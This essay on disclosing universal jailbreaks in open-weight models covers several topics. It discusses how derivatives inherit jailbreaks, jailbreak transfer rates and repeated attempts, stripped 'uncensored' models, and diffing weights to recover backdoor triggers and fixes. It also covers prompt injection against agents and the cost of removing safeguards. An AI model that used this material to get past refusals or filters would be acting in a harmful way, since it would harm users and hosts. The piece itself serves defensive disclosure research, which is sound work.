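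Some derivatives have been abandoned. By August, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face had been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total, according to the financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. (Hugging Face had put the share at about half in March, so the two figures probably rest on different counts.) A model with few downloads may still have an attentive maker, but interest in open models fades fast. Hugging Face's March report put the average period of engagement at about six weeks, roughly the length of CERT/CC's default embargo. By the time the embargo ends, a maker may well have lost interest in the model, while the people who downloaded it keep running it.

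Private deployments don't appear on any public list. A company can download a model, train it on its own documents and run it for its staff without telling anyone. Half of the Fortune 500 deploy private or open models through Hugging Face, according to the journalist 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. Hugging Face could presumably forward a notice to customers who keep private models on its servers, but it can't see what happens to copies once they leave those servers. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can monitor the use of open-weight models centrally, and that researchers often struggle to find out how far a model has spread.

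Hosts are much easier to find because they advertise for customers, and one message to a host can cover the original model and several derivatives. They also handle a lot of traffic. 龙 reports that open models handled almost a third of AI requests in June 2026 on Vercel, a cloud platform for web developers. A list of hosts leaves out the people who build products on them, but that may not matter much for a jailbreak if the host can add a filter for everyone.

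### Contact through a public page

The name of every model on Hugging Face includes the account that uploaded it, which identifies the maker in a sense but doesn't give contact details. The usual way to reach the maker is the repository's discussion page, which anyone can read. Ajibode and colleagues cite one such page as an example of users running into trouble because a model had no configuration file. A public page is fine for that kind of complaint, but a finder who described a jailbreak there would be publishing it.

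The finder could leave out the details and just ask the maker to get in touch, which works for one model. But if the same request appeared under every derivative of Granite 3.1, a reader would know within minutes which family had a serious problem and could start looking for it.

Companies usually have other channels, but Longpre and colleagues found that even experienced AI researchers had trouble knowing where to send a report, partly because developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem. Only three of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed accept anonymous reports, which would have bothered Fields.

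Individual developers are harder to reach. According to Hugging Face, independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and many of them quantise, adapt and redistribute other people's models. Someone who does this in their spare time has little reason to set up a contact address for security reports and an encryption key, which even Bitcoin Cash lacked in 2018.

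Hugging Face is the most promising private route. It can email account holders whose addresses a finder will never see, and it is a partner in FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built to send one report to several recipients. The other partners include CERT, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but none of them could reach the makers of Qwen derivatives as directly. Hugging Face would still have to decide which of thousands of accounts to trust with a warning, and would be working from the same incomplete tags as everyone else.

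### How much use can a notice reach?

Expected coverage is the sum of *s* × *r* over all the models whose makers the finder notifies, where *s* is a model's share of all use and *r* is the probability that its maker reads the notice. Nobody has figures for use across all models, so downloads have to stand in for *s*.

Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* measures how concentrated downloads were among the 3,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 9 July 2026. The last row below is interpolated on a logarithmic scale between the top 500 and the full 3,000. Its true value is at least 83%.

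| Most-downloaded models | Share of downloads in the sample |
|---|---|
| Top 10 | 24.8% |
| Top 100 | 53.4% |
| Top 500 | 79.1% |
| Top 1,000 | about 87% |

The sample mixes original models with derivatives, so the table gives only a rough idea of what share of downloads the top 10, 100 or 1,000 derivatives of one model would account for. But if downloads of derivatives follow a similar curve, a few hundred messages could reach the makers behind most of those downloads. If only half of the makers in the top 500 read their messages, and their models are downloaded about as often as the rest, the share falls to about 40%.

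Reaching the makers behind nearly all downloads is much harder than reaching those behind most of them. In the March report, the top 200 models across all of Hugging Face had 49.6% of downloads. In the August figures that 华尔街见闻 gives, 1.5% of the models had 99.2% of downloads. With 2.96 million models in total, 1.5% is about 44,000 models, nearly 27 times the number of makers that CERT/CC notified about Log4j.

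A single family can be far more concentrated than the site as a whole. On 28 October 2026, the trending page of Hugging Face's *Models* listed DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and three derivatives of it:

- DeepSeek's original had 117,000 downloads.
- A quantised copy from a research group called ISTA-DASLab had 1.38 million.
- Two copies whose names advertise that their refusals are gone had 27,100 and 9,150.

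A message to DeepSeek alone would cover 7.6% of the downloads of these four. A second message, to ISTA-DASLab, would bring that to 97.6%. The remaining 2.4% belongs to people who removed the safeguards on purpose, and there is no point in warning them that someone can get past a refusal that isn't there. This shortens other lists as well. The most popular derivative of Qwen3.8-27B on the same page, with 1.73 million downloads against the original's 7.52 million, also advertises itself as uncensored, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. (A trending page shows only what is popular that week, so there may be other copies of both models.)

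All of this rests on download counts, which are a poor measure of use. An automated test that fetches a small model every night adds many downloads without anyone talking to the model, while a host may download a model once and serve it to a million people. Hugging Face's figures also leave out private deployments and models that people get from other sites, as TNW notes in *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*.

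Many of the downloads have nothing to do with jailbreaks either. The most popular model in Friedman's sample, with 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1% of the total, turns sentences into lists of numbers for search and similar tasks. It doesn't answer requests, so it has nothing to refuse. 华尔街见闻 reports that among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion for only 1%. The latter group includes the large chat models for which a universal jailbreak would be most worrying.

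In the DeepSeek example, the original has 763 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most people who use it probably do so through a host. If so, the original might account for most of the use despite having 7.6% of the downloads, and the finder should write to the hosts first.

### Is the list too long, or incomplete?

The list looks short enough to manage. A finder can narrow down a model's public derivatives, much as the researchers narrowed down libzerocoin's copies, by dropping models that hardly anyone downloads and models without refusals. That might leave a few hundred accounts and hosts, without considering which are vulnerable.

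The libzerocoin researchers could find the live currencies because a currency needs a public network and people to trade it. Cosmos Labs had no complete list of deployments, but the ones it missed were running blockchains, which left traces that someone could look for. But a private model works just as well when no outsider knows it exists, and a company's internal fine-tune may leave no trace except one more download of the original model.

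Nobody knows the total amount of use, so nobody can calculate what share of it a notification reaches. If private deployments made up half of all use and public use followed Friedman's curve, writing to the top 500 and getting an answer from every one would cover only about 40% of all use. If private deployments made up a tenth, that would cover 71%. A finder can reasonably commit to warning the largest public makers and the main hosts, but cannot know whether that covers most of the people at risk.

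## Does a derivative inherit the jailbreak?

A warning is useful only if the recipient's model has the flaw. The developers of a blockchain fork can usually read their code to find out whether it has a flaw.

A jailbreak succeeds at some rate, perhaps nine attempts in ten on the base model, and further training can raise or lower that rate without leaving a readable trace in the weights. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared a set of public fine-tunes from Hugging Face with their base models, looking at the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing. In Sushi-Coder, a fine-tune of Qwen3-1.7B, the pattern had hardly changed, but the model's safety score was 13.5 points below its base's. To find out whether a derivative has the flaw, someone has to run the attack inputs on it and count how many work.

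### Measuring inheritance

The inheritance rate is high when most of the inputs that work on the base also work on the derivative. A high rate does not prove that the weakness came with the weights, because some inputs work on almost any model. For comparison, the finder needs to try the same inputs on a model that shares no ancestor with the base.

Suppose a finder has 100 inputs, and 80 of them work on the base model. Of those 80, 60 also work on a medical fine-tune, so the inheritance rate is 75%. On an unrelated model, 40 of the 80 work, or 50%. Descent then accounts for the difference of 25 percentage points.

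The maker of the fine-tune should care about the 75%, since an attacker can use an input regardless of why it works. For the finder, the 25 points measure how well a model's lineage predicts who is at risk.

That second figure depends on the choice of unrelated model. If the finder had picked a more resistant one, on which only 20 of the 80 inputs worked, descent would seem to account for 50 points, even though the fine-tune was the same. Open-weight models differ enough for this to matter. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues at Cisco, 2025) reports tests of eight of them, each sent 1,024 single prompts. The success rate ranged from 6.4% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to 22.0% for Mistral Large 2. Attacks over several turns of conversation succeeded 25.9% to 92.8% of the time, and the models ranked differently. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B resisted single prompts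 slightly better than Google's Gemma 3 1B, but multi-turn attacks succeeded against it 86.2% of the time, compared with 25.9% for Gemma. A fair comparison therefore needs several unrelated models and one type of attack.

Testing whether a derivative inherits a jailbreak also requires a single definition of "works". In *Jagged Robustness*, a study of compressed models, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) scored one set of answers in two ways. Checking only for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 80%, while judging whether each answer really fulfilled the request gave 46%. The samples also have to be large, because with 80 inputs, a measured rate of 75% is compatible with a true rate from about 65% to 85%.

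### From a base model to its relatives

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) report the published experiment closest to this design in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They used 75 base models of a billion parameters each, from three separate training runs on each of 25 mixtures of training data. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which made 150 models. Then they collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

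They called a prompt reliable on a model if it got past the refusals at least nine times in ten. The table shows how often a prompt reliable on one model was also reliable on a second, and how closely the two models' results correlated across all prompts.

| The second model has | Also reliable there | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| the same base | 75.0% | 0.984 |
| another base, same data | 60.9% | 0.811 |
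| another base, other data | 58.7% | 0.779 |

Shared descent adds 14 to 16 points here. The 75% figure may be too high for real derivatives, because two models that differ only in the order of their safety examples are closer than a base and a typical fine-tune. It may also be too low, because the cut-off is strict, and a prompt that slips from 18 successes in 20 to 17 counts as a failure. The contribution of descent may be larger than measured, because the models with different bases had identical safety training, which makes them more alike than two companies' models would be.

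Whether two models shared a base mattered least for the strongest attacks. When the researchers took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on another, the prompts worked 99% as often if the second model had the same base, and 92% as often if it had a different base and different data. Universal jailbreaks that work nearly every time are the most worth reporting, but knowing how models are related helps least in predicting which ones are exposed to them.

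The results can also help trace a model's base when it isn't documented. The pattern of successes on 50 randomly chosen prompts identified the base from all 75 candidates 98% of the time. Nobody has yet shown that this works after ordinary fine-tuning.

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight chat models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek, on five harmless datasets each: two of general instructions, two of programming and one of school mathematics. For each base model, they made attack inputs for 100 harmful requests and tried them on its five fine-tunes. The average share of inputs that worked on both the base and the fine-tune ranged from 62.6% for Llama 2 13B to 89.0% for DeepSeek 7B.

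These percentages are out of all 100 inputs, including any that failed on the base. The fine-tune in the invented example would score 60% by that measure, not 75%, so the inheritance rates were at least as high as the published figures. But the researchers had designed this attack to carry over to fine-tunes. An older attack called GCG, which was not designed to do so, succeeded only 9.4% to 39.6% of the time. Those lower rates are partly due to GCG being a weak attack, since it succeeded only 29.6% to 70.2% of the time even when the researchers aimed it directly at the fine-tunes.

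The comparison also included unrelated bases. Inputs made on a model's own base usually transferred best, but those made on an unrelated base often worked more than 60% of the time. Inputs made on Qwen 7B worked better against fine-tunes of DeepSeek than against fine-tunes of Qwen 7B itself. Inputs made on Llama 2 13B did worst, working on average about 37% of the time against models from other bases. Fine-tunes do inherit jailbreaks, but a good part of what looks like inheritance is a weakness shared by most models of this size.

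### What harmless training does to refusals

Tan and Wen's fine-tunes still refused almost every harmful request that came without an attack, but many fine-tunes lose this safeguard. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral 7B on two collections of ordinary questions and answers, after removing anything related to safety. They repeated each run with five random seeds, saved 150 versions during training, and gave them 440 unsafe requests. In every case the fine-tunes fulfilled substantially more of these requests than the base model did.

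The two results may differ because the studies used different requests. Fraser's set covers 44 kinds of risk, including unqualified medical and financial advice, which a model probably refuses less firmly than a direct request for help with a crime.

When Fraser and her co-workers trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, it lost far less of its safety. New content seems to cause most of the loss, and makers of derivatives usually train them to add it. The result also depends on chance. After four passes through the same data, two copies of the Llama model that differed only in their random seed fulfilled 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests. A finder who has tested one medical fine-tune of a model can't assume that another made by the same recipe will behave the same way.

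Other researchers have found the same effect in several families of open-weight models. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for measuring and repairing the damage, cites their work and an audit of publicly released models in which safety benchmark results varied even within one family.

The differences can be large. The models that Han and Takahashi audited included 11 fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B that third parties had uploaded to Hugging Face. On tests of harmful requests, eight scored as less safe than their base and three as safer. The changes ranged from 14.2 points less safe to 18.5 points safer, and five of the 11 were within three points of their base. The researchers describe the overall result as "not a uniform safety collapse". They chose well-documented models and included some that were deliberately made unsafe, so the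 counts don't show what is typical of Hugging Face.

### Compressed copies

Quantisation changes every weight slightly and teaches the model nothing new, so a quantised copy should keep its parent's weaknesses, and it mostly does. When Tan and colleagues quantised one fine-tune of each base to 8 or 4 bits, the share of inputs that carried over stayed within six points of the unquantised figure. The share was slightly higher for fine-tunes made with adapters than for ordinary ones, by up to four points. Only further training on human preferences consistently lowered it, by 5 to 13 points.

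Heavy compression can weaken refusals on its own. Agnihotri and colleagues gave 300 unsafe requests to Qwen3-4B and three compressed copies of it. The full model fulfilled 44 of them, the 8-bit copy fulfilled 40, a copy made with a method called AWQ fulfilled 33, and a plain 4-bit copy fulfilled 57. With only 300 requests, differences of this size could be luck. The rate for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B rose much more, from 57% to 78% at 4 bits, but 42% of that copy's answers were incoherent, and a judge may well count incoherent answers as failures to refuse.

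Earlier research was just as mixed. According to the review in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), moderate compression sometimes made models harder to jailbreak and heavy compression made them easier to jailbreak. Larger models behaved more consistently.

A copy can also have a weakness its parent lacks, which makes disclosure harder. Agnihotri's group found that adding a certain text to requests made the full model refuse slightly more often and the 4-bit copy slightly less often. On 426 requests with the added text, the copy fulfilled 46.2% and the full model 32.6%. The text widened the gap between them only modestly, from 8.2 points to 13.6. But a developer who tested only the original would have missed this weakness, and a quantised copy may be the version that most people download, as with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

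### Four states of a derivative

These experiments suggest four possible states, which a finder can tell apart by trying three kinds of input:

| State of the derivative | Plain harmful requests | Inputs that work on the base | Other attack inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weakness | Fail | Mostly work | May or may not work |
| Hardened | Fail | Mostly fail | Mostly fail |
| Different weakness | Fail | Mostly fail | Some work that fail on the base |
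| No safeguards left | Work | Work | Work |

Tan's lightly trained fine-tunes had the same weakness as their bases. So, for the most part, did the compressed copies.

Some derivatives are safer than their base models, though they can also be less useful. One derivative in Han and Takahashi's audit scored 18.5 points higher than its base on safety but about 30 points lower on accepting harmless requests, so it had become more reluctant in general. Another, Vikhr-Instruct, scored 6.2 points higher on safety and accepted almost as many harmless requests as its base. Either one might resist a jailbreak that works on its base, but the audit compared overall scores and didn't track individual inputs from base to derivative.

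The inheritance rate can't distinguish a hardened model from one with a different weakness, since the inputs that jailbreak the base mostly fail on both. A low rate means only that this particular jailbreak is not much of a threat. The maker shouldn't conclude that the derivative is safe, because it may have a weakness the base lacks, as the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B does.

A model with no safeguards left has an inheritance rate of nearly 100% because it answers everything, so the test needs the plain requests too. If the medical fine-tune in the invented example answered 30 of the 60 requests without any jailbreak, those 30 answers would be evidence of lost refusals, not of an inherited jailbreak. Blocking the finder's inputs wouldn't fix this, because the model would still answer those requests when asked plainly.

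Some people remove safeguards on purpose, which also reduces what secrecy can achieve, but a model's name is poor evidence that they succeeded. One derivative in the audit was labelled "abliterated", a common term for models whose makers have tried to remove the refusals, yet it scored only 1.9 points below its base on safety. Before removing such a model from the list, a finder should try a few harmful requests on it without the jailbreak.

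### Who counts as affected?

A fork either runs the faulty function or doesn't, but a derivative can be affected to different degrees, so someone has to choose a cut-off. In the invented example, a cut-off of 60% would put the fine-tune on the list but not the unrelated model, while a cut-off of 40% would include both.

One argument for setting the bar low, which Chang and colleagues at Cisco point out, is that an attacker can send the same prompt repeatedly until it works. If a jailbreak succeeds on one attempt in ten, and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. But a low bar also includes many models unrelated to the one in which the finder discovered the jailbreak.

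Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 attack inputs on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between half a billion and 70 billion parameters. For each of the 380 ordered pairs of models, they measured how well an input's strength on the first model predicted its success on the second, and how similarly the two models represented harmless prompts. Transfer was never weak between very similar models, but it was also strong between some dissimilar ones. Similarity to the jailbroken model is therefore a good reason to put a model on the notification list, but a list based only on similarity could miss vulnerable models.

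The same researchers trained models to imitate the harmless answers of a model from another family, and jailbreaks then transferred more easily between the imitators and that model. The training copied no weights from one model to another, so a family tree of models would not show the connection.

Other work gives rough figures for transfer between unrelated models. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, the attack that transferred best succeeded about 43% of the time on average when inputs made on one model were tried on others. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives an example of a single input that worked on both a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and an unrelated 125-million-parameter model. In *JailBound* (2026), inputs from one Qwen2.5 model succeeded in 36% to 50% of attempts against three smaller models in the same family and in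 24% to 50% against four Llama models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models were the least susceptible, and Google's Gemini was in between.

Closed models may therefore belong on the list too, even though their developers copied nothing. A finder can test them through their public interfaces and, if the jailbreak works, report it to several labs at once. Private fine-tunes are harder to test because an outsider usually can't run them.

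The main obstacle to testing every public derivative is the number of answers to generate and have a judge score. Trying 80 inputs 20 times each produces 1,600 answers per model, or 800,000 for 500 models. A finder would more likely test the most popular derivatives of each kind, along with a few unrelated models, and give the makers of the other derivatives an estimate.

The makers of derivatives would then have to test their own models. Seth and colleagues think the developer who did the fine-tuning can usually best measure the damage. But while a fork's developers can often check their code from a description of the bug, the maker of a derivative needs the attack inputs themselves, which are the part of the report the finder has most reason to withhold.

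## What can be fixed, and whom secrecy protects in the meantime

Suppose the maker of a derivative runs the attack inputs it was sent and finds that most of them work. The private warning helps only if somebody can then do something about the jailbreak before it becomes public.

A blockchain's operators can adopt a fix together at an agreed block, and publication can wait until they have. Operators have a strong reason to install the fix on time, because anyone who ignores it ends up on a ledger that hardly anyone else uses.

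Nothing similar makes people update a model. A copy of last year's weights still runs, and no other copy has to agree with it. A host can therefore protect its own service without waiting for anybody, whereas MANTRA's 38 validators all had to move together. But anyone who keeps the old weights can go on running them, and the jailbreak will still work on them.

### What a recipient can do

| Remedy | Who can apply it | Work for a derivative's maker | Does it reach existing fine-tunes? |
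|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained checkpoint | The upstream developer makes it, and users choose whether to switch | Fine-tune again on the new base, then test | No |
| Adapter or other small patch | Anyone who runs the model | Attach it, perhaps adjust it, then test | Partly, within one model family |
| Input and output filters | Anyone who runs the model, chiefly hosts | Run a second model, or leave it to the host | Yes |
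| Withdrawal | A host | Find another host | Yes, on that host |

None of these changes a copy that somebody has already downloaded unless that person installs something.

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights. After a report, the upstream developer can train the model to refuse the attack inputs and publish the result as a new checkpoint. This is slow, and Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, note that developers often release major versions only once or twice a year. The new checkpoint also doesn't fix existing fine-tunes, each of which contains its own altered copy of the old weights. Their makers have to redo the fine-tuning on the new checkpoint, which requires the original training data and enough interest to do the work. Each new fine-tune then needs testing, because ordinary training can weaken the refusals again, as Fraser's experiments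 showed. Makers of adapters may have less work to do, since an adapter leaves the base weights unchanged and might still work on the new ones.

Several groups have tried to make smaller fixes that people can add to a model they already have. Arif and colleagues use a prefix, a set of 50 trained vectors that go before the user's prompt. It adds 0.003% to the size of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, so a developer could send it to customers much as software companies send patches. It is about 200 times smaller than an adapter with similar safety gains, and simpler to install because it doesn't change the model's inner layers. It reduced toxic language, gender bias and compliance with harmful requests. But the researchers trained each prefix for one model, so someone who has fine-tuned that model would have to check that the prefix still works, and perhaps train another.

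Han and Takahashi made a patch that did carry over. They derived a small weight update from each base model and attached it, with no further training, to public fine-tunes of that base. They scored the models on harmful requests, cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless questions, and general ability. The Llama fine-tunes averaged 4.2 points below their base across the four measures, and the patch won back about 2.3 of those points. On harmful requests alone the fine-tunes had lost 4.9 points and the patch added 8.5, which left them safer than the base. (One of the eight models in that average was the raw Llama model from before Meta taught it to follow instructions and refuse, and it accounts for 45% of the loss.)

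On average, the Qwen fine-tunes were as safe as their base model, but unlike the Llama ones, their problem was that they refused too many harmless requests. The patch made them even safer and closed 36% of the overall gap, but the tradeoff between safety and usefulness was sharper than on Llama. Han and Takahashi also warn that publishing such patches carries risks, because research on strengthening refusals can help people who want to weaken them.

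The repair in *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) requires a little more work from the maker. The researchers build one safety adapter per model family, and the maker then adjusts its strength, one number per layer, using a few examples from the fine-tune's own field. Across five models and four tasks, fine-tuning had raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.7 points on average, and the adapter lowered it by 11.5, with almost no loss of accuracy on the tasks. The reduction was 17.5 to 26 points for the smallest Qwen model but only 2.8 to 7.7 for Llama 3 8B. Even with the adapter, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned to sort news stories still fulfilled 31% to 34% of the harmful requests. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a similar repair, which transfers refusal behaviour from the base model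 directly into the fine-tune's weights.

These last three methods mostly restore refusals that fine-tuning weakened. A new jailbreak that works on the intact base model is a harder problem, because it already gets past the refusals these methods restore. Han and Takahashi included 1,400 known jailbreak prompts in their tests, but they do not claim that the patch holds against an attacker who adapts to it. Stopping a new jailbreak would probably require a patch designed for it, and nobody has shown how well such a patch would carry over to fine-tunes.

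Filters avoid the problem of carrying over because a filter is usually a second, smaller model that reads only text and ignores the main model's weights. One filter can therefore cover every derivative that a host serves, whatever each maker changed. How well a filter works depends on the effort put into it. According to CNAS, by January 2026 testers had spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, though they did find narrower ones. In April the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Strict filters also block harmless requests, and Anthropic knowingly accepted that this would annoy users when it set Fable 5's safeguards to be cautious.

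Someone who runs their own copy to misuse it will leave the filters off. A school that runs a derivative for its pupils has no reason to leave them off, so a filter can protect the school as well as it protects a host's customers.

The bluntest remedy is for a host to stop serving the model, which takes no technical work. Casper and colleagues note that this can make a model much less accessible, even though existing copies survive. But the host's customers lose a service they depend on, and they may move to a competitor that hasn't heard about the jailbreak. This is a good reason to tell the main hosts at the same time.

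### Does the fix give the flaw away?

Cosmos Labs put its silent patch in public code, where outsiders could read it for three months before the thefts. Anyone with a model's old and new checkpoints can compare those too. Researchers call this model diffing and have become fairly good at it.

The simplest method needs only the two models' word predictions. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on ordinary web text, records which next words the new model gives a higher probability than the old one did at each position, and counts which words come up most often. A model trained on documents about baking cakes gives "cake" a slightly higher probability even in unrelated text, so the most frequent words indicate what the training was about. The method still worked when the researchers diluted the training material with twice as much ordinary text. In models with hidden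 biases, it found about a third of the biases without any guidance on where to look.

Other methods compare what happens inside the models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports tests on 33 fine-tunes, from one billion to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent given the internal differences was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as an agent that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Each fine-tune covered one narrow subject, and mixing unrelated data into the training removed most of the trace that this method relies on.

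A safety fix also changes what a model does, so the same tools should detect some of that change. The closest evidence is in *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), which examined three models that other researchers had trained to forget certain topics. Its method used only the difference between the weights before and after that training, and it detected 36% to 95% of the queries about those topics, depending on the model. So a fix that makes a model avoid a subject can reveal which subject it is.

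For a universal jailbreak, that wouldn't reveal much, since everyone knows which subjects a model should refuse. The secret is the attack input. The best evidence here comes from work on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret phrase switches on. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*) planted backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. In 11 of 12 settings, their best method ranked a word for the hidden behaviour among its first ten guesses. They also looked for the secret phrase, which ranked first or second in some settings. It ranked just as high in a control model that had seen the phrase in training but had learned nothing bad from it. The comparison therefore shows what a model has learned to recognise, whether or not that is harmful.

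A developer who trains a model to refuse a particular jailbreak also teaches the model to recognise it. The published checkpoint might then contain hints of the jailbreak's wording, although none of these researchers tried the methods on a jailbreak fix. Recovering those hints may not be easy. Petrowitsch and colleagues could defeat each of their methods by changing how they trained the model. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes. It scored 4.76 out of 5 at naming hidden topics, compared with 1.21 when they just asked the model. But an adapter trained on one kind of change was essentially useless on another, and a jailbreak fix would be a new kind.

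Hosted models reveal less, but people can still compare their answers before and after an update. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way and reports several undocumented changes, including a rise in the share of answers containing tables from 0.7% to 13.9%. That kind of change is visible in ordinary use. A jailbreak fix is harder to find because it changes the answers to only a few very unusual inputs, which an outsider would first have to guess.

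A developer who wants to keep a jailbreak secret should therefore avoid publishing a small checkpoint that fixes only that jailbreak. Including the repair in a large general update would make it harder to identify, but would delay the fix. A filter on a host's servers is better still, because it gives outsiders nothing to download. Attackers can also use what a fix reveals for much longer than they could on a blockchain, because many people will still be running the old weights.

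### Whom an embargo protects

How much an embargo prevents depends mostly on who controls the copy under attack.

An embargo on a jailbreak prevents almost nothing when attackers have the weights and can run them, because they don't need a jailbreak. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering and reports that the current defences developers add during safety training largely failed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on what happens inside models, cites an explanation that safety training often suppresses a model's abilities without removing them, so more training can bring them back. Casper and colleagues found that the best defences against tampering held for only several hundred steps of training when outsiders tested them. Many attackers don't even have to do this training, because others have published versions with the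 safeguards removed. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss alone.

Users of a hosted derivative can send the model text but can't alter its weights, so a jailbreak may be their only way past its refusals. CNAS counts "diffusion", meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak, as part of its severity. The scale runs from one sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt. Publication moves a jailbreak from one end of that scale to the other at once. An embargo delays this, giving the host time to add a filter.

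The delay mainly protects the service. A company that offers a homework helper for children doesn't want it explaining how to make weapons, even if a stripped model elsewhere will do so. The delay protects the wider public less, because a user who can't get the explanation from the homework helper can look for the stripped model.

The situation is different when the attacker and the user are different people. An AI agent acts on a user's behalf, for example by reading web pages or answering email, and an attacker can plant text where the agent will read it, hoping the agent will treat it as an instruction. The victim is the user, whose accounts the agent can reach. Stripping the safeguards from their own copy of the model doesn't help the attacker, because the attack has to work on the victim's copy. Having the weights lets the attacker practise in private, but they still need to find an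 input that works.

An embargo withholds that input, and the operator can use the time to filter what the agent reads or to stop it making payments without approval. This case is the most like that of Bitcoin Private's holders. However, many jailbreaks may be no use for attacking an agent this way. A text that gets a model to answer its own user's forbidden question won't necessarily get it to follow a stranger's instructions, so the finder has to test that separately. Adapting a jailbreak to agents may also take further work. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours but took days to extend it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

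The same jailbreak may also break a closed model. An embargo then works much as it does for ordinary software, because attackers can't strip the safeguards and the developer can repair or withdraw every copy at once. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, so a jailbroken closed model could help an attacker with things that no stripped open-weight model can do yet. A finder who considers only the open-weight model, and publishes because its safeguards were removable anyway, could accidentally expose a much stronger closed model. CNAS wants the US government to test reported jailbreaks on models across the industry before it authorises disclosure, which would catch such cases.

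### The case for publishing at once

A finder could accept all of that and still see little point in waiting. The most dangerous attackers are presumably the most determined, and they can already get an open-weight model with no safeguards. A blockchain embargo ends with the flaw fixed on the upgraded chain, but most downloaded copies of a model would be unchanged after CERT/CC's 45 days, so waiting would only delay any harm to their users. Meanwhile, makers the finder couldn't identify wouldn't know to test their models.

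This is largely right about small models. If a model fits on a laptop, somebody has probably published a version without refusals, and downloading and running that version doesn't take much skill.

The case for an embargo is harder to dismiss for large models, because even a copy stripped of its safeguards needs substantial hardware. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 763 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they would need ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes apiece. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) uses a price of $4 an hour per chip in its own estimates, which would make the total $40 an hour. A criminal group could easily afford that, though it would also need someone who knows how to set up such a system. Most people who are merely curious or angry won't go to that trouble.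 An embargo holds these people back, because they depend on a jailbreak for a hosted copy.

Most downloaded copies may stay vulnerable for good, but if a few hosts handle most of a large model's use, they can protect most of its users with filters. The embargo then needs to last only until those filters are in place. Waiting for a retrained checkpoint would add months and would still not fix the old copies.

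### Safeguards that are harder to strip out

The case for publishing at once also assumes that anyone with the weights can easily remove the safeguards. That is true of refusals, but a developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing documents on a subject before training begins. When this works, fine-tuning has to teach the model the subject, not just remove its refusals. It is too late to filter a model's training data once a jailbreak has turned up.

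*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports the best-known test, in which researchers filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with the several hundred steps that Casper and colleagues give for other defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text left the safeguard intact, which matters for derivatives because their refusals often don't survive such harmless training.

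The difference in cost is less impressive. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, estimate that one such fine-tuning run would take about ten hours on a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip, and cost roughly $50. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable training data and knows how to fine-tune a model.

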